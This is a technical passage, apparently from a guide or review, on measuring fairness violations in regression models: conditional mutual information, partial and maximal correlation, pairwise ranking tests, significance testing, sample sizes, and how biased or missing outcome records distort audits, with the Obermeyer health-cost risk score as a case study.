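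A logistic regression classifier with only y and ŷ as inputs would miss the crossing predictor, because everyone with S = +1 at y = 2 and ŷ = 3 has a counterpart at y = −2 and ŷ = −3, and no straight boundary separates the two groups. Steinberg and colleagues used a logistic regression on curved functions of the inputs and checked it by cross-validation. They caution that when a classifier cannot identify the group, it is hard to tell whether the predictions are fair or the classifier is poor. The violation looks smaller than it is if the classifier using y and ŷ is poor, and larger if the one using y alone is.

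The measure also gives little idea of how much anyone loses. Steinberg and colleagues call a normalised value of 1 maximally unfair, but ŷ = y + 0.01S reaches it with a gap of only 0.02 between the groups. A low value is more informative, because it limits what any other audit could find. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* proves this limit for any function of the prediction and any function of the attribute, provided each lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero at every outcome. The average absolute value of their conditional covariance is at most √(2I), so if I is 0.005, it cannot exceed 0.1.

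When all three variables are categorical, the same paper uses counts instead of classifiers. An auditor could do this in regression by grouping outcomes and predictions into bands, but chance differences between cells inflate the estimate. With ten outcome bands, ten prediction bands, two groups and 1,000 people, the expected estimate is roughly 0.045 when the true value is zero, which is about a third of the accurate predictor's 0.136.

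Steinberg and colleagues also proposed a density ratio. It divides the probability density of a person's prediction in one group by its density in the other, given that person's outcome, and averages the result over everyone. In the same simulations, the average was 1.02 for identical noise, 9.7 for shifted predictions and 1.7 for unequal spread. One person with a tiny denominator can dominate the average, and Steinberg and colleagues found mutual information more robust.

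They then fitted models to the crime data with an increasingly strong fairness penalty. As the penalty grew, the density ratio approached its ideal value of 1 before mutual information approached 0. They suggested that equal unfairness to both groups can cancel in the average, but this is impossible with exact probabilities. At any given outcome, the ratio averages 1 over the group in the denominator and more than 1 over the other group unless the two distributions match. The discrepancy more likely comes from errors in the classifiers.

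### Continuous attributes

Because a classifier cannot predict someone's exact age, *FairReweighing* replaces the two classifiers with two linear regressions that predict S, one from y and ŷ and the other from y alone. It treats their errors as normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ respectively. The measure, Ĉ_sep, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two resulting densities.

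This simplifies a good deal. In the data used to fit the regressions, the average squared error of each equals its own variance, so the exponents in the normal densities cancel and

Ĉ_sep = log(σ₂/σ₁) = −½ log(1 − r²),

where r is the partial correlation of ŷ and S given y. It is therefore the partial correlation on another scale. Both the accurate and the parity predictor score 0.144, close to the true mutual information of 0.136, but the crossing predictor scores 0.

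The paper's definition compares a guess from y and ŷ with a guess from y alone, but its formula for the second regression uses ŷ alone. That formula measures sufficiency, and under it the accurate predictor would score 0 and the equal-opportunity predictor 0.09.

In the tests, Ĉ_sep mostly rises and falls with the classifier-based estimate. For ordinary regression on the crime data, with race as two groups, the classifier-based estimate was 0.191 and Ĉ_sep was 0.099. FairReweighing reduced them to about 0.02 and 0.007. The two measures disagreed on which of two earlier fairness methods was better, though the differences were small. With the percentage of Black residents as a continuous attribute, Ĉ_sep fell from 0.205 to between 0.011 and 0.013. These results support using Ĉ_sep for roughly linear violations, but none of the tests checks whether it detects a violation that partial correlation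 misses.

The measure cannot be negative, so its sign cannot show which group the model favours, although *FairReweighing* states that it does. The results for the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents are all positive (0.201, 0.274 and 0.002). An auditor who needs the direction can get it from φ.

More flexible regressions would detect the crossing predictor. They would still miss a model that treats young and old people alike but middle-aged people differently. If S is age measured from the middle of a symmetric range and ŷ = y + S², the difference between ŷ and y shows how far someone's age is from the middle but not in which direction. The best guess of S stays at 0, so σ₁ equals σ₂.

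### Maximal correlation

Instead of choosing curves in advance, an auditor can search for the transformations that bring out the strongest dependence. The maximal correlation, also called HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is

HGR(ŷ, S) = the largest correlation of f(ŷ) and g(S) over all functions f and g.

The maximal correlation runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if ŷ and S are independent. For jointly normal variables, it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes, so the search gains nothing. For the crossing predictor, squaring ŷ is enough to reveal the dependence. The ordinary correlation of ŷ and S is 0, but the correlation of ŷ² and S is 0.40 because predictions for S = +1 are more spread out.

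*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed maximal correlation as a fairness measure for continuous attributes such as financial status, which avoids splitting them into groups at arbitrary thresholds.

The maximal correlation of ŷ and S measures departures from statistical parity. For equality of opportunity, it has to be computed among people with the same or similar outcomes. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) covers both criteria. Subtracting the linear effect of y from ŷ and computing the maximal correlation of the residual and S is simpler, but it misses the dependence in the crossing predictor. The residual there is 0.5Sy, and because y is symmetric around zero, 0.5y and −0.5y have the same distribution. The residual is therefore independent of S, and its maximal correlation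 with S is zero.

With two groups, we can find the maximal correlation using the classifiers from the previous method. Let q be the probability of S = +1 given y, and p the probability given y and ŷ. The squared maximal correlation at each outcome is the average of (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) among people with that outcome. For the accurate predictor at y = 0, the maximal correlation is 0.59, barely above the ordinary correlation of 0.58. For the crossing predictor, it is 1 at every outcome except zero.

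When the attribute S is continuous, every practical version of the search limits the functions it considers. Without a limit, if everyone in the sample has a different prediction, some function f maps each prediction to that person's own S, and the sample correlation is 1 even for pure noise.

Mary and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the maximal correlation from smoothed probability densities. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) objects that the smoothing relies on normal curves, which may not suit every dataset, and searches for f and g with neural networks. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, criticise both approaches. The density method never produces f and g explicitly, so nobody can plot them, and its results depend in complicated ways on how it divides the data. Neural networks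 overfit more easily and can give a different answer on each run.

Giuliani and Lombardi restrict f and g to polynomials of a chosen degree. Raising the degree never lowers the estimate, and on three real datasets degrees around 3 captured nearly all of the correlation. They also tested a version that transforms only one variable at a time, which ran almost a hundred times faster. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) lets the user choose the functions of the protected attribute. This makes the result easier to interpret but brings back the risk of choosing the wrong functions.

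### Comparing pairs of people

All the methods so far need a numerical outcome for each person. *Comparative Separation* needs only judgements about which of two people or cases has the higher outcome, which can be easier to make than ratings. For every pair of groups a and b, it computes

P(ŷᵢ > ŷⱼ | yᵢ > yⱼ, Sᵢ = a, Sⱼ = b),

the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly when the person with the higher outcome is from group a and the other from group b. With two groups there are four such rates, and comparative separation requires them all to be equal.

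The paper proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to equality of opportunity. Each rate is then one group's true positive rate times the other group's true negative rate. In the first section's lending model, the true positive rate is 75% and the true negative rate is 80% in both groups, so all four rates are 60%.

The paper leaves open whether the equivalence extends to regression. The running example shows that it does not.

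| Group of the person with the higher outcome, then the other | Accurate, S + U | Parity, U | Equal-opportunity, 0.5S + U | Crossing, y + 0.5Sy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| −1, +1 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The equal-opportunity predictor fully satisfies ŷ ⟂ S | y, but its rates range from 0.68 to 0.84. Outcomes are higher on average for S = +1, so when someone from that group is ahead of someone from the other, the lead tends to be large and the pair easy to rank, while leads in the other direction tend to be small. To equalise the two cross-group rates, a model would have to give S less weight than equality of opportunity requires.

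The paper tests only whether the two same-group rates match and whether the two cross-group rates match, to keep the chance of a false alarm the same as in its direct test of equality of opportunity. These two tests are enough for yes-or-no outcomes, but the crossing predictor passes both, because its same-group rates are both 1 and its cross-group rates are both 0.85. An auditor would have to compare all four rates to see the difference.

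In the paper's only regression test, a model predicted the effort required for 284 work items from a software project, divided into user stories and requests to fix defects. FairReweighing reduced the estimated conditional mutual information from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of random samples in which the pairwise tests found a violation fell only from 33% to 31%. The authors suggest that there was little bias to remove or that the two criteria differ in regression. The criteria do differ, and both explanations could apply to this dataset.

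Pairwise measures can also handle continuous attributes, and *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) lists a pairwise measure of equalized odds among the options. For age, an auditor could compare how often the model ranks a pair correctly when the older person has the higher outcome with how often it does so when the younger person has the higher outcome. This comparison has the same problem if outcomes rise or fall with age.

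### Separating averages from spread

A single score for all kinds of dependence does not show what to fix. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, divide violations of statistical parity into two parts:

U = Var(group averages of ŷ) + Var(group standard deviations of ŷ).

Both variances weight each group by its size. U is the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's distribution of predictions and a common compromise distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far predictions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The split is exact if predictions are normal within each group. Otherwise, differences in shape add another term.

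The accurate predictor has group averages of 1 and −1 and equal spreads, so U = 1 + 0. The equal-opportunity predictor has U = 0.25 + 0, all from the difference in averages. The crossing predictor has averages of 0 in both groups and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, so U = 0 + 0.25, which is the same total but comes entirely from the difference in spreads.

For linear models, Tierny and colleagues split the first part further into the direct effect of S, the indirect effect through other predictors, and an interaction between the two. Suppose a model predicts X − 0.5S, where X is schooling and equals S + U. The direct part is 0.25, the indirect part is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the total is 0.25. The model's negative weight on S partly offsets the effect of S through schooling.

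One test of corrections based on this split used records of over 130,000 intensive-care patients to predict a blood-pressure reading, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. Unfairness was the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. It was 0.15 for ordinary regression, 0.14 after correcting only the direct effect, and 0.03 after correcting both averages and spreads. Part of the drop from 0.14 to 0.03 may come from removing indirect differences in averages, so the result does not isolate the effect of correcting spreads.

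Because U ignores the outcome, it can misdescribe a violation of equality of opportunity. The crossing predictor's violation shows up in U entirely as a difference in spread, but at any given outcome the predictions within each group have no spread, and only the group averages differ. The auditor can avoid this by making the same split within narrow bands of y, or by using the extended check regression for averages and its squared residuals for spread.

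### Matching the measure to the data

A plot, the extended check regression and the regression of squared residuals are a sensible start for most audits, because they show who is affected and by how much. Conditional mutual information is then useful for checking whether they missed any dependence.

| Measure | Suitable data | Blind spots and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| φ and partial correlation | Numerical or coded y and S | Gaps that cancel across outcomes; unequal spread |
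| Check regression with Sy | Same | Gaps that follow other curves; unequal spread |
| Regression of squared residuals | Same | Differences in shape when spreads match |
| Comparison within bands of y | Groups; continuous S needs bands too | False gaps in wide bands; few people in narrow ones |
| Conditional mutual information from classifiers | Categorical S, any y | Patterns the classifiers cannot learn; does not show direction or size of the gap |
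| Ĉ_sep with linear regressions | Continuous or two-group S | Same as partial correlation; does not show direction |
| Maximal correlation at each y | Any, but hard to estimate for continuous S | Patterns outside the permitted functions; false alarms if the functions are too flexible |
| Pairwise ranking rates | Outcomes that can be ranked; mainly two groups | Can flag fair regressions when groups' outcomes differ; two-test version can miss violations |
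| Split into averages and spread | Groups with roughly normal predictions | Measures statistical parity unless applied within bands of y |

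## Judging whether a measured violation is more than chance

An audit covers only a sample of people, so every measure differs somewhat from its population value. Suppose an auditor draws 200 people at random from the running example and checks the equal-opportunity predictor, 0.5S + U. Its true φ is 0, but the estimate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The estimated gap between the groups at equal outcomes, 2φ, exceeds 0.1 in either direction in about four samples out of ten.

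### Why variance shares are positive without a violation

These errors in φ average out to zero. Errors in a share of variance do not, because the share depends on squares, and an estimate of −0.06 raises it as much as one of +0.06. If the errors of the check regression are normal and the true φ is zero for all q attribute columns, the squared partial correlation in a sample of n cases averages

q/(n − 2).

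With five columns and 200 cases, this is 5/198, or about 2.5%. The rise in R² has the same bias but is smaller, averaging about 2.5% of the variance that y leaves unexplained.

An auditor can correct the measured squared partial correlation, r², for this:

adjusted share = 1 − (1 − r²)(n − 2)/(n − q − 2).

When there is no violation, the adjusted share averages zero, so it is often negative. Rounding negative values up to zero brings back part of the bias.

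### The F test

The F test shows whether r² is larger than chance would plausibly make it. Its statistic is

F = (r²/q) / ((1 − r²)/(n − q − 2)).

If there is no linear violation and the errors are normal with equal variance, F follows a known distribution. With five columns and 200 cases, an F of 2.26 corresponds to an r² of 5.5%, and chance produces a larger value in 5% of samples. An r² of 4% would be unremarkable, since chance produces one at least that large in about one sample in six.

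With a single column, F is the square of the ratio of φ to its standard error, the estimated standard deviation of φ across samples. For the accurate predictor, S + U, φ is 0.5 and its standard error with 200 cases is about 0.06, so chance is not a credible explanation.

The equal-variance assumption matters most when groups differ in size. In the earlier example of unequal spread, predictions at a given outcome have a standard deviation of 1.5 in one group and 0.5 in the other. If the first group has 100 people and the second has 900, the F test gives a false alarm about 36% of the time instead of 5%. If the sizes are swapped, it almost never gives a false alarm, but it also misses real gaps. Most regression software offers robust standard errors, which allow for unequal variances.

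### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in φ without assuming normal errors or equal variances. The auditor draws n people from the sample with replacement, keeping each person's y, ŷ and S together, and reruns the check regression. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates of φ spans an approximate 95% confidence interval.

This procedure treats the prediction model as fixed. To learn how much the violation would vary with the training data, the auditor must also resample that data and refit the model. The fairml package resamples and refits, but according to Scutari's manual, its intervals are for the model's coefficients, and it uses only 200 resamples by default.

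The same method fails for variance shares. Each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so with five columns, 200 cases and no violation, the bootstrapped r² averages about 5%, compared with 2.5% in the original samples. r² is also almost never exactly zero, so the interval excludes zero even when the true value is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this failure for the variance of a classifier's accuracy across groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Sampling noise alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. Subtracting the expected noise once did not help, but subtracting it for both the original sampling and the bootstrap resampling raised coverage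 to 99.7%. On American census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true positive rates by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero.

### How many cases an audit needs

To detect a partial correlation of r with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly 7.85/r² cases. This is about 780 cases for r = 0.1 and about 3,100 for r = 0.05. In the running example, r = 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.17 between the groups. The accurate predictor has a partial correlation of 0.5, which can be detected with about 30 cases.

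The F test needs more data to detect the same share of variance when there are more attribute columns. With five columns, detecting a joint r² of 0.01 takes about 1,270 cases.

Having a small group increases the required sample size much more. Suppose S is unrelated to the outcome, and the gap is 0.2 standard deviations of the predictions among people with the same outcome and group. An auditor needs about 785 people if the groups are equally large, but nearly 20,000 if one group is 1% of the population, because only about 200 of those 20,000 belong to the smaller group.

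Combining attributes quickly produces such groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and eight age bands make 80 groups, which take 79 columns to encode. With 1,000 cases and no violation, the squared partial correlation averages 7.9%. In the running example, the gap for a group of ten people has an interval of about ±0.44, even when the comparison group is very large.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated "resolution limits" for statistical parity in yes-or-no decisions, meaning the smallest group in which their test can detect a disadvantage. If 90% of the population receives a negative decision, the limit is 35 people, and the test detects a disadvantage in a group that small only if every member receives a negative decision. Equality of opportunity is harder to audit because it also divides people by outcome, which leaves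 fewer people in each comparison. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes this problem for the narrow version of the criterion, which uses only cases with a positive outcome.

Testing many groups or attributes separately also makes false alarms more likely. *Comparative Separation* calculates that testing true and false positive rates at the 5% level each gives a 9.75% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance is 64%. A joint F test avoids this problem. The auditor can also divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this misses more real violations.

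### Why the measurement belongs on held-out data

A regression partly fits the random errors in its training data, so it predicts those outcomes more accurately than new ones. This hides violations, because a perfect predictor always satisfies equality of opportunity. A model with as many coefficients as training cases can reproduce every outcome exactly, and its φ in the training data is then zero, however large φ is for new people.

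A less extreme case is an ordinary regression fitted to 200 people, with 98 irrelevant predictors added to S and U from the running example. The model fits about half of the random variation in ε. The gap between the groups averages about 0.5 in the training data, but 1 among new people.

Methods that enforce fairness during training also need to be checked on held-out cases. *FairReweighing* proves that its correction achieves equality of opportunity, but only in the training data and under an independence assumption. If a developer compares many models on the held-out cases and keeps the one with the smallest φ, that value is probably small partly by luck, so the final estimate needs a third set of cases.

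Auditing a model only on held-out data makes the audit less sensitive. Holding out a fifth of the 810 communities in Scutari and colleagues' crime data gives an audit sample of 162, enough to detect a partial correlation of about 0.22 with 80% probability. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by holding out each part in turn, but the models it tests differ slightly from one another and from the final model.

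### A detectable violation may be small

With enough data, an auditor can detect any linear violation, however small. In a sample of 100,000 from the running example, a gap of 0.02 is more than three standard errors from zero. With 50 people, an estimated gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. A p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, depends on both the size of the violation and the size of the sample.

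Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule with significance tests, because the same threshold applies to a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. Significance tests account for group size, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* tests whether the disparity is within a stated tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero, which keeps that decision explicit.

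For regression, the auditor can report φ in the units of the outcome, with an interval, and compare it with a tolerance chosen in advance. The invented audits below use a tolerance of 0.2 for the gap in either direction, and their predictions vary as much as those in the running example.

| Cases | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.81 | Undecided |
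| 200 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.24 | Detectable and too large |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Not detectable, and within tolerance |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Detectable, but within tolerance |

A significance test alone would treat the first and third audits alike, although only the third gives evidence that the linear gap is small.

### Redrawing the protected attribute

The F test concerns only φ. To test for any kind of dependence, an auditor can compare the real data with artificial data that satisfy equality of opportunity. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, create such data by redrawing each person's S from its distribution given that person's outcome. In the running example, a person with y = 2 receives S = +1 with probability 0.88 and S = −1 with probability 0.12. Redrawing S this way preserves the relationship between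 S and y, which the condition allows and which randomly shuffling S among all the people would destroy.

1. Split the held-out cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a flexible model to predict ŷ from y and S.
3. On the second part, compute the model's average squared error using each person's real S.
4. Redraw S for everyone in the second part and compute the error again. Repeat this K times.
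5. Count the redraws whose error is no larger than the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

If S carries information about ŷ beyond y, the real values should give smaller errors than the redrawn ones. (The paper's printed formula counts the redraws with errors at least as large, which would give strong violations p-values near 1. The small p-values it reports for unfair models suggest that the authors' calculations used the correct direction.)

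The crossing predictor, y + 0.5Sy, has φ = 0 but clearly fails this test. A model that has learned the pattern has zero error with the real S and an average squared error of about 0.5 with redrawn values. With K = 999, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible. If the model in step 2 is a linear regression without the product Sy, it cannot fit the pattern, and the test has no power to detect the violation. But a poor model in step 2 does not cause false alarms, because the guarantee against them requires only independent cases, a fixed prediction rule and the correct distribution of S given y.

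That distribution is rarely known, so Romano and colleagues estimate it from training data. An auditor with census records of income and sex could estimate it from far more people than the model has scored. Errors in the estimate can produce false alarms.

In a simulation where 90% of people belonged to one group, a test for violations gave a p-value of 0.001 for an ordinary regression and 0.452 for a model trained towards equality of opportunity. The fairer model's root mean squared error was 3.33, compared with 2.29 for the ordinary regression. Romano and colleagues also tested models of medical use and crime rates on 20 random splits of the data. The p-values were small for ordinary models and spread between 0 and 1 for fairness-trained ones. Models that satisfy the condition would be expected to produce p-values spread like this, but so would models whose violations are too small to detect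 with a fifth of the data.

### Regressions with curves

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a test whose statistic resembles the partial covariance. The auditor predicts ŷ from y and S from y using any flexible regression method, multiplies each person's two residuals, and divides the average product by its standard error. If there is no violation, the result is approximately standard normal in large samples, provided the two regressions are accurate enough that the product of their average squared errors in estimating the true curves shrinks faster than 1/n.

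This corrects a fault of the F test. An earlier example satisfied equality of opportunity exactly but had a partial covariance of 0.015 because both relationships with y were curved. The F test would reject it in a large enough sample, whereas flexible regressions would fit the curves. The test with flexible regressions still misses the crossing predictor unless the auditor multiplies each product by y before averaging, and the auditor can use other weights to find other patterns.

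Inaccurate regressions cause false alarms. If both regressions are slightly wrong at the same outcomes, their errors look like a covariance between ŷ and S. Suppose these errors add 0.01 to the average product, and the products have a standard deviation of 0.5. The addition is 0.2 standard errors with 100 cases but 6.3 with 100,000, so more test data makes the problem worse unless the regressions also improve. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* where a more general test based on similar residuals raised false alarms 21% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. They caution that fitting the regressions on separate data does not by itself solve the problem.

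### What no test can guarantee

Shah and Peters proved that some such assumption is unavoidable when y is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies the condition, its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most 5%, whatever the sample size. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a violation at random in one audit out of 20. The result holds even if S or ŷ is categorical, because only y needs to be continuous.

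In an example adapted from He and colleagues, the thirtieth decimal place of y determines a person's group S, and the model adds 0.5 to the prediction for one group. Once y is known exactly, S adds no information about the prediction, so equality of opportunity holds. But no auditor can observe the thirtieth decimal place, so the data look just like those from a model that favours one group among people with the same y. A test that avoids excess false alarms even in such contrived cases cannot detect the real violations that resemble them.

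Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, examined a weaker guarantee, which requires only that the false-alarm rate for each distribution eventually fall to the chosen level, however slowly. Even then, no test can detect every violation with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. But a test can do so for any violation above a chosen size, while keeping some power to detect smaller ones.

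In practice, auditors make assumptions that rule out the contrived cases:

- **The outcome takes few values.** The auditor can then compare people with exactly the same outcome.
- **The distribution of S given y is known.** The redrawing test is then valid.
- **People with nearly equal outcomes are comparable.** The mix of groups and the distribution of predictions must change only gradually with y. The auditor can then shuffle S among people with similar outcomes, an approach that *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies with adaptive bins.
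- **The relationships have a known form.** The F test, for example, assumes straight lines and normal errors with equal variance.

For most incomes, it is reasonable to assume that the mix of men and women changes gradually, but it may jump at a minimum wage or the boundary between two pay grades. An auditor who knows of such a point should analyse the people on each side separately.

Recent audit methods often test a condition other than equality of opportunity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents CONDOR, a test for rankings produced by undisclosed formulas. CONDOR removes the influence of task-relevant features, such as education, from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining dependence between them. Replacing those features with the true outcome would turn it into a test of equality of opportunity. The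 two tests can disagree about the same model because people with the same education can have different outcomes.

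## Checking what errors in the recorded outcome do to the result

All the measures so far treat the recorded outcome as the true one. In the running example, y = S + U + ε, and the accurate predictor, S + U, has φ = 0.5. That is a violation if ε is luck that changed people's actual incomes. Suppose instead that ε is only recording error, for example because people misremember their income in a survey. The true outcome is then S + U, so the predictor is perfect and satisfies equality of opportunity. The data are the same in both cases, so no test that uses only y, ŷ and S can distinguish them.

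| | Accurate, S + U | Parity, U | Equal-opportunity, 0.5S + U |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ if ε is real | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| φ if ε is recording error | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

If ε is recording error, the equal-opportunity predictor does not provide equal opportunity, because among people with the same true outcome, its predictions are 1 lower for S = +1 than for S = −1.

This happens because people with the same recorded outcome can have different true outcomes. Among people recorded at 0.5, the true outcome averages 0.75 for S = +1 and −0.25 for S = −1. A perfect predictor reproduces this difference, which then appears in the check regression as an effect of S.

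Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain that random error in a variable leaves a regression's estimated effects unbiased when that variable is the one being predicted, but weakens or distorts them when it is a predictor. The outcome y is the predicted variable when a model is trained, but a predictor in the check regression. A noisy record can therefore be good enough to train a model on and still give a misleading φ.

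Random error can also be larger in one group. If the record is exact for S = −1 but includes ε for S = +1, the perfect predictor appears to favour S = +1 by 1 unit at a recorded outcome of −1, and S = −1 by 1 unit at a recorded outcome of 3. An auditor who added the product Sy to the check regression would find a strong crossing pattern caused entirely by errors in the record.

### Errors that favour one group

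Some records are systematically too high or too low for one group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, which has led to systematic racial bias in the readings.

Suppose the record equals the true outcome plus δS. Substituting this into the check regression gives

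ŷ = constant + ψ(true outcome + δS) + φS + residual,

so the coefficient on S for people with the same true outcome is

φ_true = φ + ψδ.

A model that reproduces the record exactly has φ = 0 and ψ = 1, so it gets a perfect score on the audit even though its true violation is δ. δ therefore measures the bias that the bias-preserving objection describes. In the earlier example, managers took one point off every woman's performance rating. With women coded −1 and men +1, δ is 0.5, and the model rates men one point above equally good women.

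If δ = 1 in the running example, recording error accounts for the whole gap in recorded outcomes, and the true outcome is U + ε. The parity predictor then has φ_true = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so it satisfies equality of opportunity. The accurate predictor's violation doubles to 1.

A model trained on such a record can learn δS only as far as its inputs reveal S. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) similarly concludes that a model scoring written applications is more likely to inherit the bias in past decisions the more its numerical summary of the text encodes group membership. Small errors can matter a great deal. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the training data damaged equal opportunity more than removing members of the group did. When a fifth of the positives were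 changed, leaving the group out of training altogether was better than including it.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The standard real case is a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for health needs.

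Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the score looked fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

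These comparisons measure need among patients with equal scores, so they test sufficiency. Obermeyer and colleagues chose this test because the score is meant to find people with complex needs. A test of equality of opportunity would compare scores among patients with equal need, and the two criteria generally conflict when outcomes differ between groups. Black patients in the study averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20, so some gap in illness at equal scores could exist even if the score satisfied equality of opportunity.

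Another figure from the study is more directly relevant to the criterion: Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A perfect predictor of cost would reproduce that gap. The true gap between equally ill patients may be larger, since anything that keeps patients from being treated could also keep them from being diagnosed.

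To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs among the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

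The models differ only moderately in how well they find costly or ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured outcome.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's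 *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later compared the same three outcomes using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample size is enough to identify the least biased one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data to show that adding a predictor to a model can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true one. If two people have equal arrest records but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. The same person is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, adding it to the model therefore improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of crime.

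### Outcomes observed only for some people

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends them money. If the choice of borrowers depended only on the prediction and the eventual outcome, an audit of borrowers cannot show a violation where the whole population has none, but it can make a real one look smaller. For example, if the bank lends to everyone with a prediction above 0, the accurate predictor's gap between the groups at y = 1 is 1 among all applicants but 0.55 among borrowers, because the cut-off removes low predictions, mostly from the group S = −1.

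Selection that treats the groups differently distorts the result more. Suppose the bank required a prediction above 0 from people with S = +1 and above 1 from people with S = −1. Among borrowers with y = 1, the equal-opportunity predictor then averages 0.79 for S = +1 and 1.42 for S = −1. It seems to favour S = −1, the group that faced the higher threshold, although it has no gap among all applicants. The accurate predictor favours S = +1 by 1 unit among all applicants, but seems to favour S = −1 by 0.2 among these borrowers.

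The auditor also has to decide which population to assess fairness in. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a firm that women know not to apply to. Its hiring may look fair relative to its applicants only because its reputation has already changed who applies.

A common remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes with another model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) works out the resulting error for one measure, the difference between two groups' shares of correct decisions. Each group's share is off by its rejection rate times the average error in its estimated outcomes. So the same average error in both groups still distorts the comparison when their rejection rates differ. For example, if the estimates overstate repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the bank rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the measured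 difference is off by 4 points.

### Recent experiments with faulty records

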